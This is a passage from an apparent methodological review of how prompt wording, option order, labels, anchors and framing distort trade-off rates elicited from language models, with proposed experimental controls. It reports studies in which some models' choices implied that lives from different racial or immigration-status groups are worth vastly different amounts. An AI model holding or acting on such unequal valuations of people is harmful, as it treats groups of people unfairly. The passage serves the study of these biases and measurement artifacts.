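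A premium of 22% is a factor of only 1.22, far below the factors found for an hour's wait. The difference comes from the slope of the choice curve and does not mean that wording affects the models less when they choose between products. Without extra sentences on either product, each 1% on the price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds by about 1.1, which corresponds to a steepness `b` of about 110, against roughly 6 in the waiting question. Comparing two nearly identical headphones on price is easier than weighing money against waiting time. With the "keep" and "return" sentences, `b` fell to about 10, so the wording flattened the curve as well as shifting it.

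Buecheler and colleagues also show that choice rates are a poor measure of what a sentence is worth in price. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time and the "keep" product 72% of the time, but the first sentence was worth a price difference of 1.6% and the second 22.3%. Framing gaps in percentage points, as in the risky-choice experiments, can therefore rank two effects in the wrong order.

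### Moral dilemmas with new labels

Some artifacts can't be expressed as an equivalent change in an amount, because the experiment didn't vary one. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran dilemmas that Takemoto had adapted from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They gave Llama 2 7B 50,000 scenarios and compared the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Changing the labels reversed almost all of the model's apparent preferences, such as those between old and young or pets and humans.

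The scenarios were partly the cause. Takemoto's program put the choice that spared more people under "Case 1" 6,256 times and under "Case 2" only 2,086 times, with similar imbalances for most other traits. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour saving more people. Llama 2 7B, which almost always chose "B" under the new labels, seemed to favour saving fewer.

With balanced scenarios, the larger models showed clearer preferences, but individual answers still changed. The new labels changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Two coin flips disagree half the time, so Llama 2's answers under the two sets of labels were effectively unrelated. Replacing only the separators between parts of the prompt with double bars changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so about half of the labels' effect on that model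 may be ordinary instability. Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed if the same prompt had simply been repeated.

### Why a high correlation does not show that a rate is stable

The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report between phrasings may show that the ordering of outcomes is stable. But the rates between lives depend on small differences between utilities divided by a slope, and a correlation is a poor guide to whether those differences are stable.

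Suppose the utilities of all outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a rewording moves each good up or down by a random amount with standard deviation `δ`, the same for every quantity of that good. The correlation between the two sets of utilities is then

`r = 1 / √(1 + δ²)`

The gap between two goods moves by √2 × δ, and the rate between them by a typical factor of

`exp(√2 × δ / a)`

where `a` is the slope of utility against the logarithm of quantity. The slopes in the table are illustrative.

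| Correlation between phrasings | Typical factor on a rate, `a = 0.5` | Typical factor on a rate, `a = 0.25` |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

A correlation of 0.95, which would look excellent in most fields, is compatible with typical shifts of more than sixfold. The fitting rule also allows errors. At its limit of 0.05 for the mean squared error, a good's utilities typically miss the fitted line by 0.22, which at a slope of 0.5 is a factor of 1.6 in quantity.

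Correlating the logarithms of the rates themselves would not help, because a correlation ignores scale. If a rewording halved every log rate, the old and new log rates would correlate perfectly, even though a rate of 10:1 would have become 3.2:1 and a rate of 100:1 would have become 10:1. A researcher who wants to show that rates are stable should report the factor by which each one changes.

### Ratios larger than the known artifacts

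The October 2025 update of the exchange rates reports ratios too large for a threefold or fourfold shift to explain. GPT-5's choices implied that a white life was worth about a twentieth of a life from any other racial group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that it was worth an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Grok 4 Fast weighted the groups almost equally, so models differ by up to a factor of 20 on the same question. The largest ratio came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers implied that one undocumented immigrant was worth about 7,000 agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

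Nobody has tried spelling out the losses on these models, so it is unclear how the effect of that wording would carry over. It could act as a constant factor, at most 4.3 for GPT-4o, or it could remove a constant share of the distance from parity, 72% for GPT-4o's rate between US and Japanese lives. The two assumptions give similar results for small ratios but diverge for large ones.

| Reported ratio | After a factor of 4.3 towards parity | After 72% of the log distance disappears |
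|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 7,000 | 1,600 | 12 |

Under either assumption a preference remains, but a ratio of 20 may stand for anything from about two to 20.

The update also has an artifact of its own, because its list of groups included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" the most of all the groups, more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" the second least, below native-born Americans. The choice of name therefore changed the rate by a factor of more than 40. If "illegal aliens" were used instead, the ratio of 7,000 would shrink to between about 100 and 175. For GPT-5, the rates for the two names differed by a factor of about 11. A model may be responding to the names' opposite political overtones, but a rate between lives should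 not depend on them.

This makes a group's name the largest English-language artifact measured on rates between lives. The effect is larger than GPT-5's ratio of 20 in one model and about half as large in the other. Nobody has published rates for the same racial groups under several names, so it is unknown whether "white" and "Black" carry similar overtones for these models.

### The artifacts side by side

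The factors below can't be compared directly across rows, because each depends on the slope of the choice curve in its own experiment. Where a study reported several models or features, the table gives the range.

| Artifact | Study | Models | Shift as a factor | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses spelled out, rates between lives | nostalgebraist's rerun | GPT-4o | 1.2 to 4.3 | 44% to 82% of the distance from parity |
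| Two names for one group, rates between lives | October 2025 update | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 | Over 40; about 11 | Largest racial ratios in the update: 18 to 20 |
| First-person wording, price of a wait | Cedro and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.04 to 6 | Typical factor between models: 4.6 |
| Language of the prompt, price of a wait | Cedro and colleagues | The same six | 1.1 to over 1,040 | Typical factor between models: 4.6 |
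| Order of two rooms | Reusens and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 to 3.3 | Highest against lowest model: 1.3 to 10, by feature |
| Richer or barer description of a feature | Reusens and colleagues | The same three | About 2 to over 4, partly information | Highest against lowest model: 2.2 to 4.4 |
| "Keep" or "return" wording in a listing | Buecheler and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1.22, and over 1.26 for coffee machines | Twelve rewrites of one description: 1.02 to 1.08 |
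| Percentage or fraction in a listing | Buecheler and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1.00 | Twelve rewrites of one description: 1.02 to 1.08 |
| Gain or loss wording in risky choices | Chandramouli and Gernand | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No direct measurement; 1.5 at an assumed slope | Gap between original and paraphrases, six models: 7 to 50 points |
| Buying or selling price | Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | No direct measurement |
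| Option labels in moral dilemmas | Oh and Demberg | Four open-weight models | No direct measurement; 20% to 53% of answers changed | New separators: 11% to 28% of answers changed |
| Digits or number words | None | None | No direct measurement | No direct measurement |
| Other amounts in view | Marks and Vollberg | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 nano | 2.3 to 3.6 for ratings; no direct measurement for choices | No direct measurement |
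| First value shown | None | None | No direct measurement | No direct measurement |

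## Design controls and how much each removes

An experimenter can remove some causes of artifacts, such as anchors, from the prompt. Others are unavoidable, because one option has to come first and every outcome has to be worded somehow. The experimenter can only vary these, measure how much the trade-off rate changes, and decide whether an average over the versions is meaningful.

### Fresh contexts and both option orders

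Asking each question in a fresh context keeps earlier amounts and answers out of the model's input. It doesn't remove the effects of the question's wording or of changes in the model between questions. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave GPT-4o the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. The model said Yes to diverting it in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but could not confirm it.

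An experimenter who ran the gain frame one week and the loss frame the next would have mistaken that drift for a framing effect. The simplest protection is to ask all versions of the question in random order within one session. Himmelreich also recommends saving the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it.

Asking each question in both option orders deals with a preference for the first or second position. Suppose that the first position adds `c` to an option's log-odds, and that the log-odds would otherwise be `L`. The average over the two orders is

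`P = ½ × [σ(L + c) + σ(L - c)]`

where σ is the logistic function. At `L = 0` the two terms add up to one, so the average is exactly one half and the switch point is correct however large `c` is. The averaged curve is flatter, though. With `c = 2`, its slope at the switch point is only 42% of the original slope. This hardly matters if the experimenter reads off the switch point, but fitted utilities depend on the size of every preference. It is safer to fit the position effect as a separate term than to pool the answers first.

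Counterbalancing can't recover a trade-off rate when a model's answer depends only on an option's position or label. GPT-4o mini answered Yes to nearly every version of the trolley problem, including one in which Himmelreich reversed the meanings of Yes and No. Averaging such answers gives a flat line at one half, with no switch point. The order of the options can also affect whether a model answers at all. In the footbridge problem, where saving the group requires pushing a person to their death, OpenAI's o3-mini refused in 86% of runs when the prompt asked for "Yes or No" and in 52% when it asked for "No or Yes". Studies should therefore report refusals for each version instead of dropping them.

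### Both frames, and one standard form

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of gain and loss wording in advice. It uses 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario was written with gain, loss and neutral wording at four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts.

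Seven models answered each prompt in a fresh context at a temperature of 0. They recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). Only 42 groups (0.63% of all complete groups) reversed between "yes" and "no", and the other changes were all to or from "uncertain".

| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no |
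|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

In at least 92% of the changes, the advice was less favorable to the proposed action under loss wording than under gain wording. It moved from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. Loss wording also raised the risk rating, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people who rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing the frame found that the responses under loss wording presented the action as riskier.

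The benchmark measures advice rather than switch points. It doesn't raise an amount until the model changes its answer, and its four probabilities are far apart. If a model moves from "uncertain" to "no" at a 40% chance of success, its threshold has crossed that level, but we don't know by how much, so we can't convert the result into a factor on a rate. The benchmark does show that the answer format can hide much of a framing effect, because an experimenter who counted only reversals would have concluded that framing had almost no effect on these models.

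Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on 32 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each prompt three times. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing. The other replaced the probability statement with a standard form that gives the chances of both success and failure.

| Prompt | Recommendations that differed between the frames |
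|---|---|
| Original templates | 36.8% |
| Conversational rewrites | 34.2% |
| Conversational rewrites with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Standard form | 6.7% |

Repeating an identical conversational prompt changed the recommendation 7.1% of the time, so the standard form reduced the difference to the noise level. The standard form turns the gain and loss statements into the same sentence, so only noise can make the answers differ. This removes the frame before the model sees it, so the result is not evidence that the models became less sensitive to framing.

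It also doesn't show which of the earlier answers was right, and Zhang and colleagues point out that stable advice can be bad. The standard sentence mentions success first, which may itself favour the gain frame. An experimenter could check this by putting the chance of failure first in half of the questions.

### Outcomes stated in full

In the rerun of GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives, stating who survives and who dies in each option removed 44% to 82% of the distance from parity.

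Himmelreich's experiments suggest that a fuller description can also affect whether a model answers the question. The original trolley prompt contained only "You know the Trolley Problem" and a question about whether to pull the lever. GPT-4o answered Yes in 14% of runs and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. When the prompt described the situation, GPT-4o answered Yes in every run. On the footbridge problem, the description raised o3-mini's share of Yes answers from 2% to 71%, and its refusals fell from 86% to zero. GPT-4o never answered Yes to either version of that problem.

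Stating a question in full limits it to one reading, which may not be the reading behind an earlier result. The experimenter should therefore treat the full statement as a clearer question, not as a correction of the earlier rate.

### Number formats, ranges and starting values

There are no direct measurements of how number formats, ranges or starting values affect a model's switch point, so the argument for controlling them is based on how switch points are estimated.

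To control for number format, the experimenter asks the same question with digits and with number words, and with the same sum in euros and in cents. If the rates agree, the experimenter can pool them. If they don't, the difference is the size of the artifact, but the experimenter can't tell from this comparison which format is better. A format chosen to suppress one problem may create another. In one of Jhang's later experiments, when models gave probabilities on shorter scales than the usual 0 to 100, their answers matched a number in the question much less often but were also less accurate.

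A wide grid of amounts protects against censored switch points, and it costs less than it seems to. With `Q` questions spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the approximate standard error given earlier for the log switch point becomes

`√(ln(max/min) / (Q × b))`

For the same range and total number of questions, the spacing between refunds barely affects precision, provided that the steps are small compared with the width of the choice curve. Sixteen runs at each of 20 refunds give about the same precision as four runs at each of 80. Widening the grid from €1–€100 to €0.10–€1,000 doubles its logarithmic width, so reaching the same precision takes twice as many questions.

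Using two overlapping ranges in fresh contexts tests the fit, which a single range, however wide, can't do.

Randomising the starting value is a weaker control than its name suggests. In a staircase with fresh contexts, it spreads out the error caused by a poor start. In a conversation or a visible list, where the model sees the first value, it prevents all the answers from leaning towards the same number, but the average still leans towards the middle of the starting values. Take a true price of €10, starting values with a geometric mean of €100, and an anchoring elasticity `h` of 0.2. The average measured price is

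`10^0.8 × 100^0.2 = €15.85`

Random starts do make the pull measurable. The experimenter can regress the log price on the log starting value, read `h` from the slope, and calculate

`ln r0 = (ln r - h ln A) / (1 - h)`

which returns €10. This works only if the pull is the same at every starting value.

### Several estimates in one answer

People's guesses often improve when they guess more than once and average the results. To test whether the same is true of language models, Jhang asked them for five weighted estimates in a single reply and took the weighted mean. The comparison covered six model configurations and five types of judgement, including anchoring, hindsight and base-rate neglect.

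Jhang preregistered 45 tests, not all of which compared the two ways of asking. Eleven showed an effect in a definite direction, but only one of those effects clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b did worse when it gave five estimates than when it gave one, ending up about 10 percentage points further from certainty after learning that an event had happened.

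Anchoring weakened in Qwen3-8B and strengthened in gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3's index for random anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and the ratio of its answers after the high anchor to those after the low anchor fell from 2.15 to 1.3. For gpt-oss, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20 and the ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.17. These comparisons were descriptive and not part of the registered tests.

A follow-up found that part of the problem came from the request itself. Asking for weights increased errors by 2 to 4 percentage points and widened the gap between positively and negatively framed versions of a question by 3.9 points. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given, instead of taking a plain average, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Five prices in one reply should not count as five independent measurements, because the later prices depend on the earlier ones and the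 request may change them all.

### How much a paraphrase changes

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured framing effects and a paraphrase baseline on the same decisions. They collected 24,070 two-option decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reframed these in three ways: telling the story in language that favours particular values, presenting one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, and describing one option more vividly. They also wrote paraphrases with no intended frame, and swapped the option labels to control for position.

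The table gives the share of decisions that changed for three small open-weight models, first under the new frame and then under a paraphrase.

| Change of frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden story | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid wording | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

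Vivid wording changed 17% of Llama's decisions, no more than paraphrasing alone did. Without the paraphrase control, those changes would have been attributed to vividness. About four fifths of Llama's paraphrase flips came with a shift of less than 15 points in the probability of an option, so they mostly involved choices that were already close. More than half of the flips from value-laden stories came with larger shifts.

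The excess over the baseline probably overstates what a neutral change of frame would do. Hwang and colleagues designed each frame to favor the option the model had not chosen, while the paraphrases favored neither option. Some frames may also have altered the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably answer the two versions differently, even though the model that scored the rewrites rated them highly faithful.

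### Reasoning, instructions and changes to the model

Reasoning before the answer lowered every model's price for an hour's wait, and reasoning models handled gambles more like calculators. But the evidence on framing doesn't support using reasoning to remove distortions from the measurement. Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and instructions to be objective both increased the number of decisions that changed with the frame. In the advice benchmark, the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations more often than GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model.

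Himmelreich's results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the question. On the trolley problem, the two reasoning models answered Yes in 86% to 100% of runs whatever the wording, while GPT-4o ranged from 14% to 100%. On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models varied far more than GPT-4o. An experimenter interested in both modes needs to measure the rate with and without reasoning, using the full set of controls each time.

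Hwang and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive to framing. Their method, VALIGN, requires no training. It adds a prompt that asks the model to rely on its core values, pushes its internal activations towards a direction associated with those values, and removes the directions that respond to vividness and time. Across all three frames, the share of decisions that changed fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen.

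Consistency training goes further and changes the model's parameters. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it as encouraging a model to keep either its outputs or its internal activity stable across clean and altered versions of the same input.

Such methods may be useful to a developer who wants a steadier assistant, but neither is a control for measuring an existing model's rate, because each changes the model being measured. They could also remove something that matters. For example, a method that suppresses directions sensitive to immediate and distant consequences might weaken the model's response to waiting time, which is one of the stakes in the question about the hour's wait.

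### Dividing a choice among the phrases of the prompt

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) proposes an audit that divides the effect of changing several prompt features at once among those features. The paper's current version tests four open-weight models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer. In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise.

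The audit uses ten small edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and an eleventh that raises the price of flight A to $350. Each edit is either present or absent, which gives 2,048 versions of the question. The effect of an edit is its Shapley value, the average change in the log-odds from adding that edit, taken over every order in which the edits could be added. The Shapley values add up to the total change in the log-odds from making all eleven edits.

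Raising the price from $200 to $350 shifted Muse Glimmer's log-odds by -3.25 under the original wording and by -2.50 with all ten edits. The increase is 0.56 in natural logarithms, so these shifts imply a steepness `b` of about 5.8 and 4.5 respectively. The edits therefore made the curve less steep. They also moved the log-odds by about 0.5 towards the cheaper flight. At the original slope, that is equivalent to a factor of `exp(0.5/5.8)`, or 1.09, in the price of flight A, about $18.

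Other questions were less stable. Mohammadi varied the prices and travel times to make 16 versions of the choice. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the versions, ignoring the direction of each effect. For Google's two Gemma 4 models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of them.

Mohammadi then added the word "only" before the $200 price in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. Under the original wording, "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. It raised the probability in 347 of the wordings, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, so a test of a single wording could have found an effect in either direction, or none.

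The audit also has a measurement floor, estimated from checks on the software that runs the models, because numerical differences can move a score slightly even when nothing of interest has changed. The floor is much higher for experimenters who sample answers, because of sampling noise. The audit doesn't remove any artifact, and its averages can hide effects. For example, the average effect of "only" was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled.

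### When versions can be averaged

Averaging over versions of a question is legitimate if the versions mean the same thing. A useful test is whether a careful person who answered two versions differently would want to correct one of the answers. They would if they had priced an hour differently from sixty minutes, or if their answer had changed with the order of two options, with the use of digits or number words, or between "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of failure" when success and failure are the only outcomes.

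Averaging over wordings makes sense only if they ask the same question. "Should I push the person?" and "Is it morally permissible to push the person?" ask different questions, because an action can be permissible without being advisable. In Himmelreich's footbridge experiments, GPT-4o mini said Yes to the permissibility question in 92% of runs and to the "should" question in at most 7%. The midpoint, about 50%, does not measure the model's answer to either question. Mohammadi left out two edits, including the change from "do you prefer" to "would you choose", because readers could dispute whether the meaning stayed the same.

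Questions about lives can be read as comparing pieces of news or as choosing between rescues, and each reading also needs its own rate. An average of the two rates would depend on how many questions of each kind the experimenter happened to write.

Even when the versions are equivalent, the experimenter should fit each one separately and average the logarithms of the switch points, rather than pool the answers. Suppose a model switches sharply at €2 under one wording and at €50 under another. The pooled answers stay at 50% between €2 and €50, so they don't identify a switch point, and a single curve fitted to them would be nearly flat. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model hardly responds to money. Separate fits recover both switch points, and the experimenter should report their ratio, 25, along with their geometric mean, €10.

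### A design with five factors

An experimenter can combine these controls in a factorial design, which varies several features at once. Suppose the goal is to estimate from a model's choices how many lives in country X trade off equally against 100 lives in country Y. The experimenter asks each question in a fresh context and states at the start that only one of the two groups can survive. Five features vary, each with two levels. The effects in the last column are invented for illustration.

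| Factor | First level | Second level | Illustrative effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | X in option A | Y in option A | 1.2 |
| Frame | Options say who survives | Options say who dies | 2.0 |
| Number format | Digits | Words | 1.1 |
| Range for X | 1 to 1,000 people | 10 to 10,000 people | 1.3 |
| Random number shown first | 20 | 2,000 | 1.2 |

All combinations make 2 to the power 5, or 32, cells, but half of them are enough to estimate the five main effects. If the levels of each factor are coded as -1 and +1, the half to keep is the 16 cells whose five codes multiply to +1. Each level still appears in eight cells, and each pair of levels from two factors in four. This half design cannot separate a factor's main effect from the interaction among the other four factors, but that interaction is rarely large. Someone who expects strong interactions between pairs of factors should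 run all 32 cells, because estimating the mean, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions would use up all 16 results.

Each cell gives one switch point. Expressed as a rate `r`, its logarithm is modelled as

`ln r = m + e1 x1 + e2 x2 + e3 x3 + e4 x4 + e5 x5`

where each `x` is -1 or +1. The geometric mean of the rates is `exp(m)`, and moving a factor from its first level to its second multiplies the rate by `exp(2e)`. If some switch points are censored, the experimenter can instead fit one logistic curve to all the answers, with the same terms inside the switch point.

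Each cell should also have its own randomly assigned paraphrase. The scatter left unexplained by the five factors then includes the paraphrase baseline, so the fit compares every effect with ordinary rewording. With `b = 2`, a standard error of 0.10 for each log switch point requires about 345 questions per cell, or 5,500 for the half fraction.

Suppose the geometric mean is a rate of 3 and the unexplained scatter between cells has a standard deviation of 0.20, of which sampling accounts for 0.10. The 95% margin on each effect is then a factor of about 1.25. The frame's effect of 2.0 is well outside that margin, the range's effect of 1.3 is just outside it, and the other three could be noise. The interval around the rate depends on what it is meant to cover.

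| What the interval covers | Margin as a factor | Interval for a rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise only | 1.05 | 2.9 to 3.2 |
| All unexplained scatter, for the average over these versions | 1.12 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| The rate another question of this kind would give | 2.4 | 1.2 to 7.3 |

The last row adds the variance due to the five factors, the sum of the squared `e` values, to the unexplained variance. The resulting interval is the one to report with the rate, because it shows what to expect if someone else asks the question in another reasonable way. In this example it still narrowly excludes parity. It covers only variations like those in the design, and not, for example, a change of language.

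Averaging is also more neutral for some factors than for others. Order has only two levels, so averaging over them cancels a constant position effect. But the experimenter chooses the two random numbers, and the average is biased towards their geometric mean of 200. The correction used for random starting values applies here too.

### Checks with a known answer

Some questions have a right answer, so they can test whether the method is accurate as well as consistent. In the simplest, the model chooses between saving more or fewer people of the same kind, such as 200 or 100 people from country Y. If it sometimes saves the smaller group, it is answering partly at random or according to the option's position or label, and the share of such answers estimates how often this happens. Running the full design with country Y on both sides is a stronger test, because the trade-off rate must then be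 one to one in every cell.

To test for framing effects, Jhang used questions that can be answered by arithmetic. A population is 60% group A and 40% group B, and the prompt states either the groups' success rates or their failure rates. Both versions ask for the overall chance of success, which was 43%, 46% or 57%. If a model gives different answers to the two versions, at least one is wrong, and the size of the error can be measured against the correct figure.

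A model that passes the known-answer questions in one version may fail them in another. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and simulated robot instructions, found that open models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency, answering a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, sometimes within the same frame. The known-answer questions should therefore appear in every cell of the design.

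Passing known-answer checks is necessary but doesn't prove much about difficult trade-offs. In Mohammadi's audit, every model chose the better flight with probability above 90% whenever one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. But when the cheaper flight was slower, adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing it from 44% to 53%. The checks are least informative about trade-offs between different goods, where the choice curves can be much flatter.
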